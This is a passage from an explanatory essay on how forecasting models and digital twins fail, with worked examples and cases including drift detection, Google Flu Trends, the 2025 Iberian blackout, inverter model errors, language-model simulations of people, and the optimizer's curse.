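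The standard error of a mean of $n$ checks is $10/\sqrt{n}$, which is 2 cartons for 25 checks. The threshold is therefore 6 cartons, and a bias that grows by 0.5 a week reaches it in week 12. In general the time is

$$t = \frac{3\sigma}{b\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $b$ the weekly growth in bias. Halving the delay takes four times as many checks.

| Checks a week | Alarm threshold | Alarm if outcomes arrive at once | Alarm if outcomes arrive 8 weeks late |
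|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 cartons | About week 12 | About week 20 |
| 100 | 3 cartons | About week 6 | About week 14 |

The average error reaches the threshold in these weeks, but random variation often triggers the alarm sooner. With 25 checks made promptly, the alarm has a 50% chance of sounding by week 9. The bias keeps growing during any wait for outcomes. By week 20, each warehouse sells 10 more cartons a day than forecast, or 50 over a five-day delivery, which uses up most of a 60-carton reserve.

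A lower threshold of two standard errors would detect the bias sooner, in week 8. But chance would then cause a false alarm about once every 44 weeks, compared with once in 14 years at three standard errors. A firm that watches 100 products separately would get more than two false alarms a week on average at the lower threshold. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) treats this trade-off between delay and false alarms as the central problem of choosing a threshold.

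Experiments show that late outcomes delay the detection of change. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) tested detectors on artificial streams of 20,000 records with a change halfway through. When outcomes arrived 1,000 or 2,000 records late, his monitor took exactly that much longer to detect concept drift. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a simulation with mental-health data in which precision, the share of positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. With outcomes a month late, an alarm based on precision did not sound during the simulation, which covered only about a month. It might have sounded later, but the model would have been making worse decisions in the meantime.

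### Detecting drift without outcomes

Some outcomes, such as whether a borrower repays a loan, take months or years to learn, so many organisations compare recent inputs with a reference set instead. This detects covariate shift, but it can't detect concept drift unless the inputs also change, as *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains in its review of earlier benchmarks. For example, when an office goes paperless, its paper use falls, but the inputs to a model that predicts paper use can stay the same.

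In Oda's tests, a detector that monitored only inputs found the covariate shift within 1,000 records but missed every concept drift. Detectors that monitored errors raised alarms on covariate shift as well as concept drift, although retraining would achieve little under covariate shift. Oda's own monitor estimates the changes in $P(X)$ and $P(y \mid X)$ separately. It made no mistakes in 40 runs on small, clean, artificial problems, but it still needs outcomes to estimate the change in $P(y \mid X)$.

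False alarms are common too. The population stability index, popular in credit scoring, sorts each input into bins and computes $\sum_i (p_i - q_i)\ln(p_i/q_i)$, where $p_i$ is the recent share of records in bin $i$ and $q_i$ the reference share. Users often treat a value above 0.2 as drift. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, drew daily batches for 30 days from census data that never changed. With 50 records a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days, and with 200 records, on fewer than two. The alarms came from sampling noise, which with ten bins and 50 records gives an expected index of about 9/50, or 0.18, for each of the 14 inputs. Another standard test, maximum mean discrepancy, hardly ever raised a false alarm, but it missed nearly all the real changes, even when Singh shifted everyone's age by 20 years.

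An alarm threshold is harder to set on live data, because neighbouring records resemble one another and the system is seldom completely stable. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports that thresholds tuned on shuffled records gave false alarms in 68 to 99 per cent of runs on two real streams in their natural order. Tuning on the natural order removed the false alarms, but the detectors then missed almost all the faults the researchers had inserted.

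### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began to estimate flu levels in the United States from web searches, which were available sooner than the official figures that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiles from doctors' reports. According to *Social media*, a review of tools for tracking outbreaks, Google tested 50 million common queries against past CDC figures and combined the 45 that matched best. Early reports put the accuracy of its estimates at 97 per cent. But Google had only 1,152 data points to match, so some queries were bound to fit by coincidence or because they also peaked in winter. Its engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, for example.

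Google Flu Trends missed the H1N1 flu pandemic of 2009, which began outside the usual season. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a paper from Google and the CDC, evaluated a version that Google had updated in September 2009 with data from the start of the pandemic. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the updated version's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's figures.

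The cause is disputed. Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely explanation than news about flu prompting healthy people to search, because a burst of news can hardly account for two years of overestimates. In 2011 Google announced that it was suggesting additional search terms, and in 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as fever. Both could produce more flu searches from the same number of sick people. In the notation above, the function $f$ that turned illness $x_0$ into search counts changed while $x_0$ stayed the same. Google never published the 45 queries, so outsiders couldn't test this explanation directly.

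The drift could be corrected because the CDC's figures arrived only about two weeks late and one week's error predicted the next. A model that combined Google's estimates with the late CDC figures and corrected for recent errors had less than half the average error of Google's alone. It was also more accurate than a forecast from the late CDC figures alone, which was itself more accurate than Google's. Google announced a redesign after the 2012–13 season. In *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) evaluated the redesigned model over the next season and were not convinced that it had fixed the problem. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

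### How much accuracy models lose

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets: flight delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four clinics and two weather series. In each simulated deployment, they trained a model on one year of data up to a random date, tested it some time later, and divided the later error by the error at the start. Errors grew with the model's age in 91 per cent of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Some models got worse gradually, but others failed abruptly after a long period of accuracy. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then deteriorated, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate.

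Airports and shares make up 26 of the 32 datasets, so the 91 per cent is not an estimate for models in general. Vela and colleagues argue that this ageing is distinct from data drift because they excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the outcome. But that exclusion doesn't rule out ordinary concept drift, because an outcome can look steady while its relation to the inputs changes.

*Temporal Generalization* (2025) also reports performance losses, on tasks ranging from summarising news to classifying land use in satellite images, and *Drift Happens* (2026) finds that losses increase with the gap between training and test dates. The size of the loss varies a great deal, however. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* describes models of deaths in Hong Kong intensive care units, each trained on a single year and tested on 2018. The model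 trained on 2008 data, ten years older than the test data, had an AUROC of 0.852, only slightly below the 0.878 of the model trained on 2017 data.

AUROC can also hide the error that matters for the decision. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model to predict from the first nursing assessment whether an emergency patient would need a bed. The training data covered 133,814 visits to a hospital near Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017. They then ran the model, unchanged, on the 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. Its average AUROC was 0.875, slightly better than in training, yet its forecast of the number of beds needed was off by an average of 7.42 beds a day. The error had been almost zero on the training data, where a model is expected to do well, but it was also small in early 2018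 and grew from there.

Both results can hold because AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients. The hospital saw about 208 patients a day. If the model overstated every patient's chance of admission by 3.6 percentage points, the ranking would not change, but each day's forecast would be about seven and a half beds too high. The error would not affect a doctor who uses the model to decide whom to see next, but it would mislead a manager who uses it to staff the wards.

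### Why live data do not prevent drift

A digital twin receives new data all the time, so it might seem safe from drift. But the data usually correct only part of the model. A simulation computes the next state from the current one:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t; \theta)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the action and $\theta$ the parameters, such as average daily demand. Live data correct $s_t$, but $\theta$ and the structure $f$ stay the same unless a person or another program changes them. Kapteyn and colleagues' drone twin updates some parameters, but only those its designers made adjustable.

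Correcting the state often can even hide the problem. Suppose staff count every carton in the warehouse each evening, and the model assumes sales of 40 a day when true sales are 55. Its prediction for the next evening is 15 cartons too high, and that evening's count corrects the error, so the figure on the screen is never off by more than 15. But the decision to reorder depends on the next five days, over which the model's error grows to 75 cartons, more than the whole reserve.

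Marquardt, Cleophas and Morgan (2021), in *Indolence Is Fatal*, demonstrated the problem with two simulations, one representing a real production line and the other its digital shadow. Because they had built both, they knew exactly how the two differed. When a worker left a station on the "real" line and they did not update the shadow, the average queue lengths in the two simulations differed by up to 4.92 items, or more than 65 per cent. A late update brought the gap back below 2 per cent. They note that a company may be unable to feed such a change to its model, for instance where regulations forbid it to monitor workers' breaks. A live feed covers only what the organisation measures, and the model leaves out some factors that affect the outcome.

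Some mismatches were hard to detect. When the shadow had the right average working speed but the wrong pattern of variation around it, the difference in queue length was not statistically significant. That shadow might still mislead someone who used it to predict the effect of a new schedule.

### Recalibrating and retraining

Recalibration adjusts a model's output without changing how it weighs its inputs. For a model that predicts a probability $p$, the usual form is

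$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p'$ is the corrected probability, and engineers fit $a$ and $b$ to recent outcomes. The intercept $a$ moves all the predictions up or down. The slope $b$ makes them more or less extreme. For example, setting $b = 1$ and $a = -0.69$ halves the odds, so that a predicted risk of 20 per cent becomes 11 and one of 50 per cent becomes 33. The ranking does not change.

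Adjusting the intercept is enough when only the general level of the outcome has changed. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of an intensive care registry in Silesia, Poland, from 2010 to 2020, calls this level drift. In structural drift, the weights of the individual inputs change, and only re-estimating the model helps. In the Silesian data, the association with death differed significantly between periods for 15 of 37 risk factors, but the changes partly cancelled out. The fitted model still ranked patients as well as before but predicted too many deaths at the end of the study, so a new intercept would have corrected most of the error. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends adjusting the intercept and slope first, then retraining part of the model, then all of it.

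Retraining can repair concept drift, but it needs recent outcomes. In Oda's artificial streams, it raised accuracy from 0.604 to 0.862 after one change in the rule linking inputs to outcomes. After a pure covariate shift, it used 2,000 labelled records and raised accuracy only from 0.894 to 0.896. At the Australian hospital, retraining every six months cut the average error to 4.02 beds a day, and retraining every three months cut it to 4.48, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither schedule stopped the error from growing over the six years. Williams and colleagues always retrained on all the data since 2016, and suggest that this may have obscured recent changes.

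It is hard to choose how much history to train on. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, studied a model that predicts deaths among 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Updating the model when a drift alarm went off worked better than updating it at fixed intervals, and using only the latest 60 days of data worked best. The published gain in AUROC over an unchanged model, 0.44, is too large to be credible because it would mean that the old model did worse than a coin toss. Only the direction of the result is useful. But a short history can leave out important patterns. When Vela and colleagues trained a weather model on three months of data instead of a year, its errors rose and fell with the seasons and peaked higher.

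Updating too quickly carries a different risk, because a mismatch between model and data can come from an error in either one. Marquardt and colleagues slowed down a worker on their "real" line, then "corrected" the shadow by changing the queue length at which that worker starts to help. The queues seemed to match again, and only a statistical test showed that a difference remained. The shadow now had two errors, the old speed and a false rule for when the worker helps.

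A faulty sensor can lead to the same mistake. Suppose the warehouse's scanner starts to miss one carton in four, recording 30 sales a day when 40 cartons leave. The forecasts are now 10 too high, so the drift alarm sounds. If the software responds by retraining, it sets demand at 30 and lowers the reorder level from 260 cartons to 210. The forecasts then match the scanner and the alarm stops, but customers still take 200 cartons while a delivery is on its way, which leaves a reserve of 10 instead of 60. The missed scans also inflate the stock record by 10 cartons a day, so the order goes out even later. Before retraining, a clerk could count the cartons on one day's outgoing lorries. The scanner needs repair if there are 40, and the model needs retraining if there are 30.

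## When the model leaves out something that matters

A model can mispredict a system that has not changed if its designers left out something that affects the outcome. The paper warehouse's software has no variable for floods, so it predicts that every delivery will take five days. More records of ordinary deliveries would improve its estimate of the usual delivery time, but it still would not predict the eight days a delivery takes during a flood.

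### Wrong numbers and wrong structure

Engineers distinguish two ways a model can be wrong. Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right value of some number in the model, such as average daily demand. Structural error, or model discrepancy, is the mismatch with reality that remains when every parameter has its best possible value.

The statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan put both into one equation in 2001. In the notation of *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019), it reads

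$$y(x) = \eta(x; \theta) + \delta(x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $x$ stands for the conditions, $y$ for the measurement from the real system, and $\eta$ for the model's output with parameters $\theta$. $\delta$ is the discrepancy and $\epsilon$ is the measurement noise. Averaging repeated measurements under the same conditions reduces the noise but not the discrepancy.

Kennedy and O'Hagan estimate $\theta$ and $\delta$ together. As *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) explains, they describe their expectations about $\delta$ with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves that encodes how large and how smooth the discrepancy is likely to be. Without $\delta$, fitting forces $\theta$ to make up for whatever the model lacks.

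### How tuning hides an omission

Suppose a delivery firm predicts the energy use of its electric vans from distance alone, at $\theta$ kilowatt-hours per kilometre. Its engineers mean $\theta$ to represent the rolling resistance of the tyres, and they leave out air drag, which grows with the square of the speed. The vans' true consumption per kilometre at $v$ kilometres per hour is

$$0.10 + 0.00002\,v^2$$

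So far the vans have driven only in town, at about 50 kilometres per hour. Drag adds 0.05 at that speed, which makes the true consumption 0.15. The engineers fit $\theta$ to the past trips, get 0.15, and find that the model now forecasts town trips very well.

The tyres account for only 0.10 kilowatt-hours per kilometre, so the fitted value is 50 per cent too high. The error does no harm until the firm makes a decision outside its past experience. If it sends a van with a 60 kilowatt-hour battery onto the motorway, the model predicts a range of 400 kilometres. The true consumption at 100 kilometres per hour is 0.30, so the battery runs out after 200 kilometres. If the firm considers tyres with 20 per cent less rolling resistance, the model predicts a saving of 0.03 per kilometre, but the real saving is 0.02.

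More data of the same kind would not help. If single trips have a standard deviation of 0.01, then 400 trips give a 95 per cent confidence interval for $\theta$ of 0.149 to 0.151. The true rolling resistance lies far outside this interval, which is narrow because it covers only uncertainty about the parameter and assumes the model's structure is correct. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) recounts how Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed in 2014 that ignoring model discrepancy can make estimates and predictions both biased and overconfident.

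Adding $\delta$ to the van model solves part of the problem. The town trips fit equally well with $\theta = 0.15$ and no discrepancy, or with $\theta = 0.10$ and a discrepancy of 0.05, so we can't tell from the data which is right. For this reason, *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* warns against interpreting tuned parameters physically when the model has a discrepancy. Forecasts are less affected, because both combinations give 0.15 for a trip in town. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, find more generally that the method can produce unreasonable parameter values and still predict the physical response fairly reliably.

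That reliability holds near the data. Far from the data, a Gaussian process falls back on its starting assumption, usually an average discrepancy of zero with a wide margin of error. For the motorway, the corrected model might forecast roughly 0.15 with a very wide interval. It would still leave out air drag, but the wide interval would give the firm reason not to plan a 400-kilometre trip.

Calibrating under several operating conditions makes it easier to distinguish parameter values from model discrepancy. One trip at 100 kilometres per hour would reveal the missing drag, which another thousand trips in town would not show. A workshop could also measure the tyres' resistance separately, which determines $\theta$ without using the van model.

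### Predicting under past practice and predicting an intervention

An omission can also mislead when the decision itself creates the new conditions. Suppose the paper warehouse has 100 customers, 50 large offices and 50 small ones. Each month the manager phones 50 of them to ask for orders, mostly large ones.

| | Customers | Called | Cartons each, if called | Cartons each, if not called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
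| Large offices | 50 | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Small offices | 50 | 10 | 20 | 15 |

A call adds five cartons to any customer's order. The software has no record of office size, only of who got a call and how much each customer ordered. Customers who got a call ordered 44 cartons on average, and the others ordered 21. A forecast based on these two averages will stay accurate as long as the manager keeps choosing whom to call in the same way.

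The manager asks what would happen if she called everyone. The model, whose past forecasts have all been good, predicts 100 × 44 = 4,400 cartons, a gain of 1,150 over the present 3,250. In reality the large offices would order 2,500 and the small ones 1,000, a gain of only 250. If each call costs as much as the firm earns on ten cartons, the 50 extra calls cost as much as it earns on 500, so the firm would lose money by following the model.

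Statisticians write the quantity the model learned as $E[y \mid x]$, the average outcome among cases where $x$ happened. The manager needs $E[y \mid do(x)]$, the average outcome if someone makes $x$ happen. The two differ here because office size influences both who gets a call and how much they order, which makes size a confounder. If the software had recorded size, it could have compared called and uncalled customers within each size group and found the difference of five cartons. Without that record, neither more past data nor testing the model on past months would reveal the error. The manager could detect it by calling only 50 randomly chosen customers for a month.

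The same gap exists wherever a model guides action, because choosing between options requires predicting the effects of interventions. A good forecasting record under past practice is weak evidence that a model can do this.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes the collapse to a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, differences in regulation, rapid drops in output and generator disconnections. In several of these, operators could not see something important or their calculations left it out. Others involved rules and equipment, and would have been dangerous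 however good the operators' models were.

The collapse began with voltage that was too high. Voltage depends on reactive power, which Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*. In an alternating-current grid, coils and capacitors store energy and return it, a hundred times a second in Europe. This back-and-forth flow is reactive power. It does no useful work, but equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. Reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so operators have to control voltage locally. A heavily loaded power line absorbs reactive power and a lightly loaded one can produce it, so voltages tend to rise when lines carry little power.

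On the morning of the Iberian blackout, the operators' coordinated calculations showed that the grid was N-1 secure, meaning that it could survive the loss of any one component, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, explain how this kind of check can miss the failure that followed. The usual real-time version computes flows and transmission voltages after each possible loss, once the grid has settled. It leaves out the relays inside power plants that disconnect the plants when the voltage gets too high.

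It is less clear what the Spanish control room had on its screens. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that the reports it examined did not document which decision tools the operator used or how they performed. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid EPRI, an American research institute, for the review. Both would benefit from a finding that faulted the grid operator, but the remark about missing documentation is easy to check against the reports.

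### What operators could not see

Spain relied on conventional power stations to absorb reactive power when voltages rose. Ten were available on the day of the blackout, fewer than usual. pv magazine reports that operators could not monitor in real time the gap between the reactive power the system required and what generators supplied. They knew only what they had requested, much as the operators at Three Mile Island knew only that they had ordered the valve to close. Several large plants met the required value less than 75 per cent of the time, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Bialek and pv magazine say instead that the plants supplied less than 75 per cent of the amount requested, but the panel's own briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), supports Power Magazine's account.

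The companies that run the local networks also had no production data for generators below one megawatt, which are mostly solar panels on roofs. When rooftop panels switch off, the houses below them start to draw power from the grid, which looks to the operator like a rise in demand. In the last minute before the first large disconnection, net demand on the local networks rose by about 317 megawatts. The investigating panel attributes part of this to small generators switching off and part to appliances that draw more power at higher voltage. Investigators learned about the rooftop panels largely because two inverter manufacturers volunteered aggregate data.

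The relays that disconnect a plant often measure voltage inside the plant or on the far side of a transformer, rather than where the operator monitors it. When the first transformer, near Granada, disconnected, the transmission voltage was 417.9 kilovolts, according to Albustami and Taha, well below Spain's upper limit of 435. The panel also found plants whose relays were set below the limits the rules required, and some that tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. An operator whose model assumed that plants followed the rules would have expected these plants to stay connected.

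The oscillations were visible, but the standard response to them had a side effect. From 12:03, the voltage, frequency and power on the Iberian grid oscillated 0.63 times a second for about five minutes. Later analysis traced this to the controls of a renewable plant. At 12:19 a slower, well-known type of oscillation began, in which generators in Iberia swing against those in eastern Europe. Operators followed a protocol agreed between the French and Spanish grid companies by reconnecting power lines, cutting exports and disconnecting some reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power.

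The oscillations died down, but the measures also raised the voltage, because less power now flowed through each line and fewer reactors were absorbing reactive power. Voltages stayed within the operating range at this stage, according to ENTSO-E's briefing. The protocol was sound for damping oscillations, but it did not account for how little room the voltage had left to rise.

EPRI adds that operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. Automated security tools typically rerun every five or ten minutes, so during rapid switching operators can end up acting on results that no longer match the grid.

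### The last 90 seconds

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants in Spain reduce output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip, 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Plants in five provinces trip, 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
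| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Spanish rules required most renewable plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to the power they generated, whatever the voltage, so they absorbed less when they generated less. Albustami and Taha estimate that the 500-megawatt reduction removed about 100 megavars of absorption (the megavar is the unit of reactive power). The loss of the Granada transformer removed another 165. Each loss raised the voltage at other plants, whose relays then disconnected them too.

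Reactors could have absorbed the excess, but Spanish operators switched them by hand. About 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and manual control was too slow to connect the rest in the final 38 seconds.

The automatic defence plan was also designed for a different emergency. It disconnects customers when the frequency falls, which is the right response to a shortage of generation. In this case it disconnected customers whose equipment was absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further. Bialek notes that blocking the plan would not have prevented the blackout, because the cascade was already too far advanced.

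### How much of the blackout was a modelling failure

With better models, the operators might have known that the margin was thin, but they would still have lacked fast voltage control. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating generators, would not have kept Iberia's grid synchronized with the rest of Europe's.

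Some of the weaknesses were known before the blackout. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, reports that Spain's grid operator had already asked to change the rule that stopped renewable plants from helping to control voltage, and was waiting for the regulator's approval. Portugal already used its renewable plants to help control voltage. In Spain, conventional plants that fell short on reactive power faced no penalty. Spain also allowed its high-voltage grid to run up to 435 kilovolts, against 420 elsewhere in Europe, although plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440. Bialek thinks the underlying cause was that institutions expanded renewable generation faster than they adapted the way the grid was run. In April 2026 Spain's competition regulator opened investigations into the grid operator and the large generating companies,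 but it had not reported results by August.

The missing data also limited the investigation. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that plant owners had no fault records for some of the early disconnections. As a result, the panel could not establish why most of the 928 megawatts tripped.

Albustami and Taha built a tool to address this gap in the security calculations. For each possible event, it computes the voltage at every overvoltage relay over the moments that follow and predicts which plants would trip as a result. If the data about a plant are too poor to support a conclusion, it reports that instead of assuming the plant is safe. On simulated grids, including one with 2,000 nodes that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that set off a second trip within the time window. These tests show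 that the calculation works given the relay settings or realistic bounds on them, but collecting those settings on a real grid may be harder than doing the calculation.

### Power plants that do not match their models

Solar farms, batteries and most wind farms connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters whose software determines how the plant reacts when the voltage or frequency jumps. Plant owners file models of this behaviour, which grid planners use to simulate faults. Since 2016, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, has found that many plants respond to real faults in ways the simulations did not predict.

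Ten large disturbances involved unexpected losses of output totalling about 15,000 megawatts. NERC reported in *Level 3 Alert Essential Actions IBR Performance and Modeling* (2025) that planning studies had not predicted these events and that its own studies could not reproduce them afterwards. A model that fails to reproduce an event even with hindsight has a serious fault in its settings or structure.

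NERC (2025) asked plant owners for the settings in use and compared them with the models on file for 150 plants to find out how much of the problem came from the settings. The comparison appears in its findings from the *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies Alert*.

| Setting | Owner's two model records match each other | Plant setting matches owner's model file | Plant setting matches the grid-wide model |
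|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to frequency changes, yes or no | 96% | 87% | 87% |
| Strength of response to high frequency | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Voltage at which low-voltage mode starts | 93% | 38% | 27% |
| Voltage at which high-voltage mode starts | 95% | 52% | 37% |

The owners' two model records nearly always agreed on the voltage settings, but the plants often behaved differently. Both records probably came from the same source, so a planner who compared them would have found reassuring agreement even where both were wrong.

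The percentages count any mismatch, whatever its size, so they do not show how many models would have given wrong answers. Owners reported the plant settings, and NERC did not inspect them. Many owners had trouble finding basic information about their equipment, and some left the whole form to manufacturers or consultants. That makes the exact figures uncertain, but it is also evidence that owners could not easily have kept the models correct.

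RTO Insider's *NERC Warns Many Inverters' Information Not Up to Date* reports that only 7 per cent of owners submitted both a standard model and one specific to the manufacturer's equipment, as NERC and federal guidance recommend. Most of the errors in the table are wrong parameters, which a technician could correct by reading the settings off the equipment, but that would not fix a standard model that lacks the protective function that trips the plant.

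The evidence on batteries is thinner. NERC (2023) examined two widespread losses of battery output in the western grid, in March and April 2022, that followed ordinary faults cleared normally by protective equipment. According to Utility Dive, NERC concluded that batteries may share the systemic performance problems of solar plants. Two events are too few to establish how common the problem is. In November 2025, NERC sent the federal regulator new standards for verifying generator models and checking them against real events. The standards were still under review in February 2026, according to the *IBRWG Update* (2026) from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator.

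### Simulated people

Researchers and companies now also build models of individual people. They start with a general language model, such as GPT or Llama, and give it detailed information about one person, such as answers to earlier surveys or an interview transcript. They then ask it to answer a new question as that person would. If the real person has answered the same question, they can compare the two answers.

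Builders call a language model's simulation of a person a digital twin, but it usually lacks the regular updating that the National Academies' definition requires. Its profile of the person contains only what they happened to reveal. The language model fills the gaps with patterns from its training text, which reflect what people who fit a similar description tend to write or what others write about them. Anything about the person that is neither in the profile nor predictable from it ends up in Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy term, $\delta$.

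*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) measures how much language-model simulations of individual people miss. Across 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation, it compares people's answers with those of language-model twins built from each person's earlier responses to more than 500 questions. The correlation between a person and the matching twin averaged 0.20. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without any personal information.

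A correlation of 0.20 means that the twins' answers account for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. If answers follow a normal distribution, a twin that scores above the average for twins belongs to a person who scores above the average for people about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. People answer inconsistently, so even a perfect twin would fall short of a correlation of 1, but 0.20 is far too low to predict the answers of a particular customer or voter.

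The researchers describe five distortions:

- Insufficient individuation: the twins' answers differ from one another less than people's do.
- Stereotyping: the twins lean too heavily on group characteristics such as age, sex or party.
- Representation bias: the twins imitate some groups of people better than others.
- Ideological bias: the answers tilt towards particular social or political views.
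- Hyper-rationality: the twins reason more carefully, or know more, than the people they stand for.

A model that understates how much people vary can ruin a decision even if it gets the average exactly right. Suppose 1,000 people rate a new product from 0 to 100, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. About 106 of them rate it above 75. If their simulated twins have the same mean but a standard deviation of 10, only about six do. A company that needs 50 enthusiastic buyers would drop the product based on the twins' ratings, even though it would have found about twice that many.

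The most favourable result the researchers cite comes from a team that built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, these twins reached a relative accuracy of 85 per cent, which is their accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers, for example, the twins match 68 per cent of people's answers.

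High accuracy and a low correlation can occur together. If 70 per cent of people answer yes to a question, a twin that always answers yes will be right 70 per cent of the time without distinguishing between people. Interviews may also give a language model better material than questionnaires do. The General Social Survey asks familiar questions whose typical answers are probably well covered in training text, while many of the 164 outcomes came from new experiments. The interview study is therefore better evidence that twins can reproduce known attitudes. The 19 studies are a more relevant test of reactions to something new, although they tested only one way of building twins.

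Buyers of such twins usually want to know how people will react to something new. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* describes researchers and practitioners quickly adopting twins for social science and policy research, encouraged by bold promises from the industry. A firm that asks its twins how customers would respond to a price rise is asking about an intervention, and twins that matched last year's survey may still get the answer wrong. Adding more twins does not solve this, because they all run on the same language model. Averaging thousands of answers cancels out random errors but leaves any bias the twins share.

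## Why the option that looks best in the model tends to disappoint

A model can overstate the value of the option it recommends even when its predictions are right on average. When the warehouse software chooses among thirty suppliers, for example, the one that looks cheapest is often one whose cost it has underestimated. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse.

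### Why unbiased estimates give a biased winner

Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ the model's estimate of it. The estimates are unbiased, which means that each $V_i$ equals $\mu_i$ on average. Let $w$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is truly best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof:

$$V_w - \mu_w \;\geq\; V_w - \mu_b \;\geq\; V_b - \mu_b$$

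The left-hand inequality holds because $b$ has the highest true value, and the right-hand one because $w$ has the highest estimate. Since $b$ does not depend on the estimates, $V_b - \mu_b$ averages zero. The winner's disappointment, $V_w - \mu_w$, therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever estimation errors can change which option wins.

In the 2006 paper's simplest example, every option is worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single estimate has a 16 per cent chance of exceeding 1, but the chance that at least one of ten does is 82 per cent. The highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options, 1.54 with ten and about 2 with thirty, and all of that is error. If all thirty suppliers really charge $20 a carton and the software's predictions have a standard deviation of $1, the supplier that looks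 cheapest will appear to charge about $18.

The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, because errors are then less likely to change the winner. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give these figures for three options with evenly spaced true values:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
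| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper had put the disappointment at a gap of 1 at only 0.22, because the simulation behind it contained an error.

Errors that all the options share do not add to the curse. If the software overstates every supplier's cost by $2, the ranking stays the same. But the error still matters if the manager also has to decide whether to buy at all.

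### What a faster simulator changes

Suppose the warehouse uses a simulator to look for a better delivery schedule. The true savings from possible schedules average zero, with a standard deviation of $10,000 a year, and the simulator's errors have the same standard deviation. Half the variance of the estimates is therefore error, so on average only half of any estimated saving is real.

| Schedules compared | Best estimated saving | Its real saving | Disappointment |
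|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $21,800 | $10,900 | $10,900 |
| 1,000 | $45,800 | $22,900 | $22,900 |

A faster simulator that lets a firm compare 1,000 schedules instead of ten doubles both the real saving and the amount by which the model overstates it. The firm can lose money if it acts on the estimate. If any new schedule costs $30,000 a year in overtime, a firm that compares ten schedules estimates a saving of $21,800 and keeps the old one. A firm that compares 1,000 estimates $45,800 and switches, but the real saving is about $22,900, so it loses about $7,100 a year.

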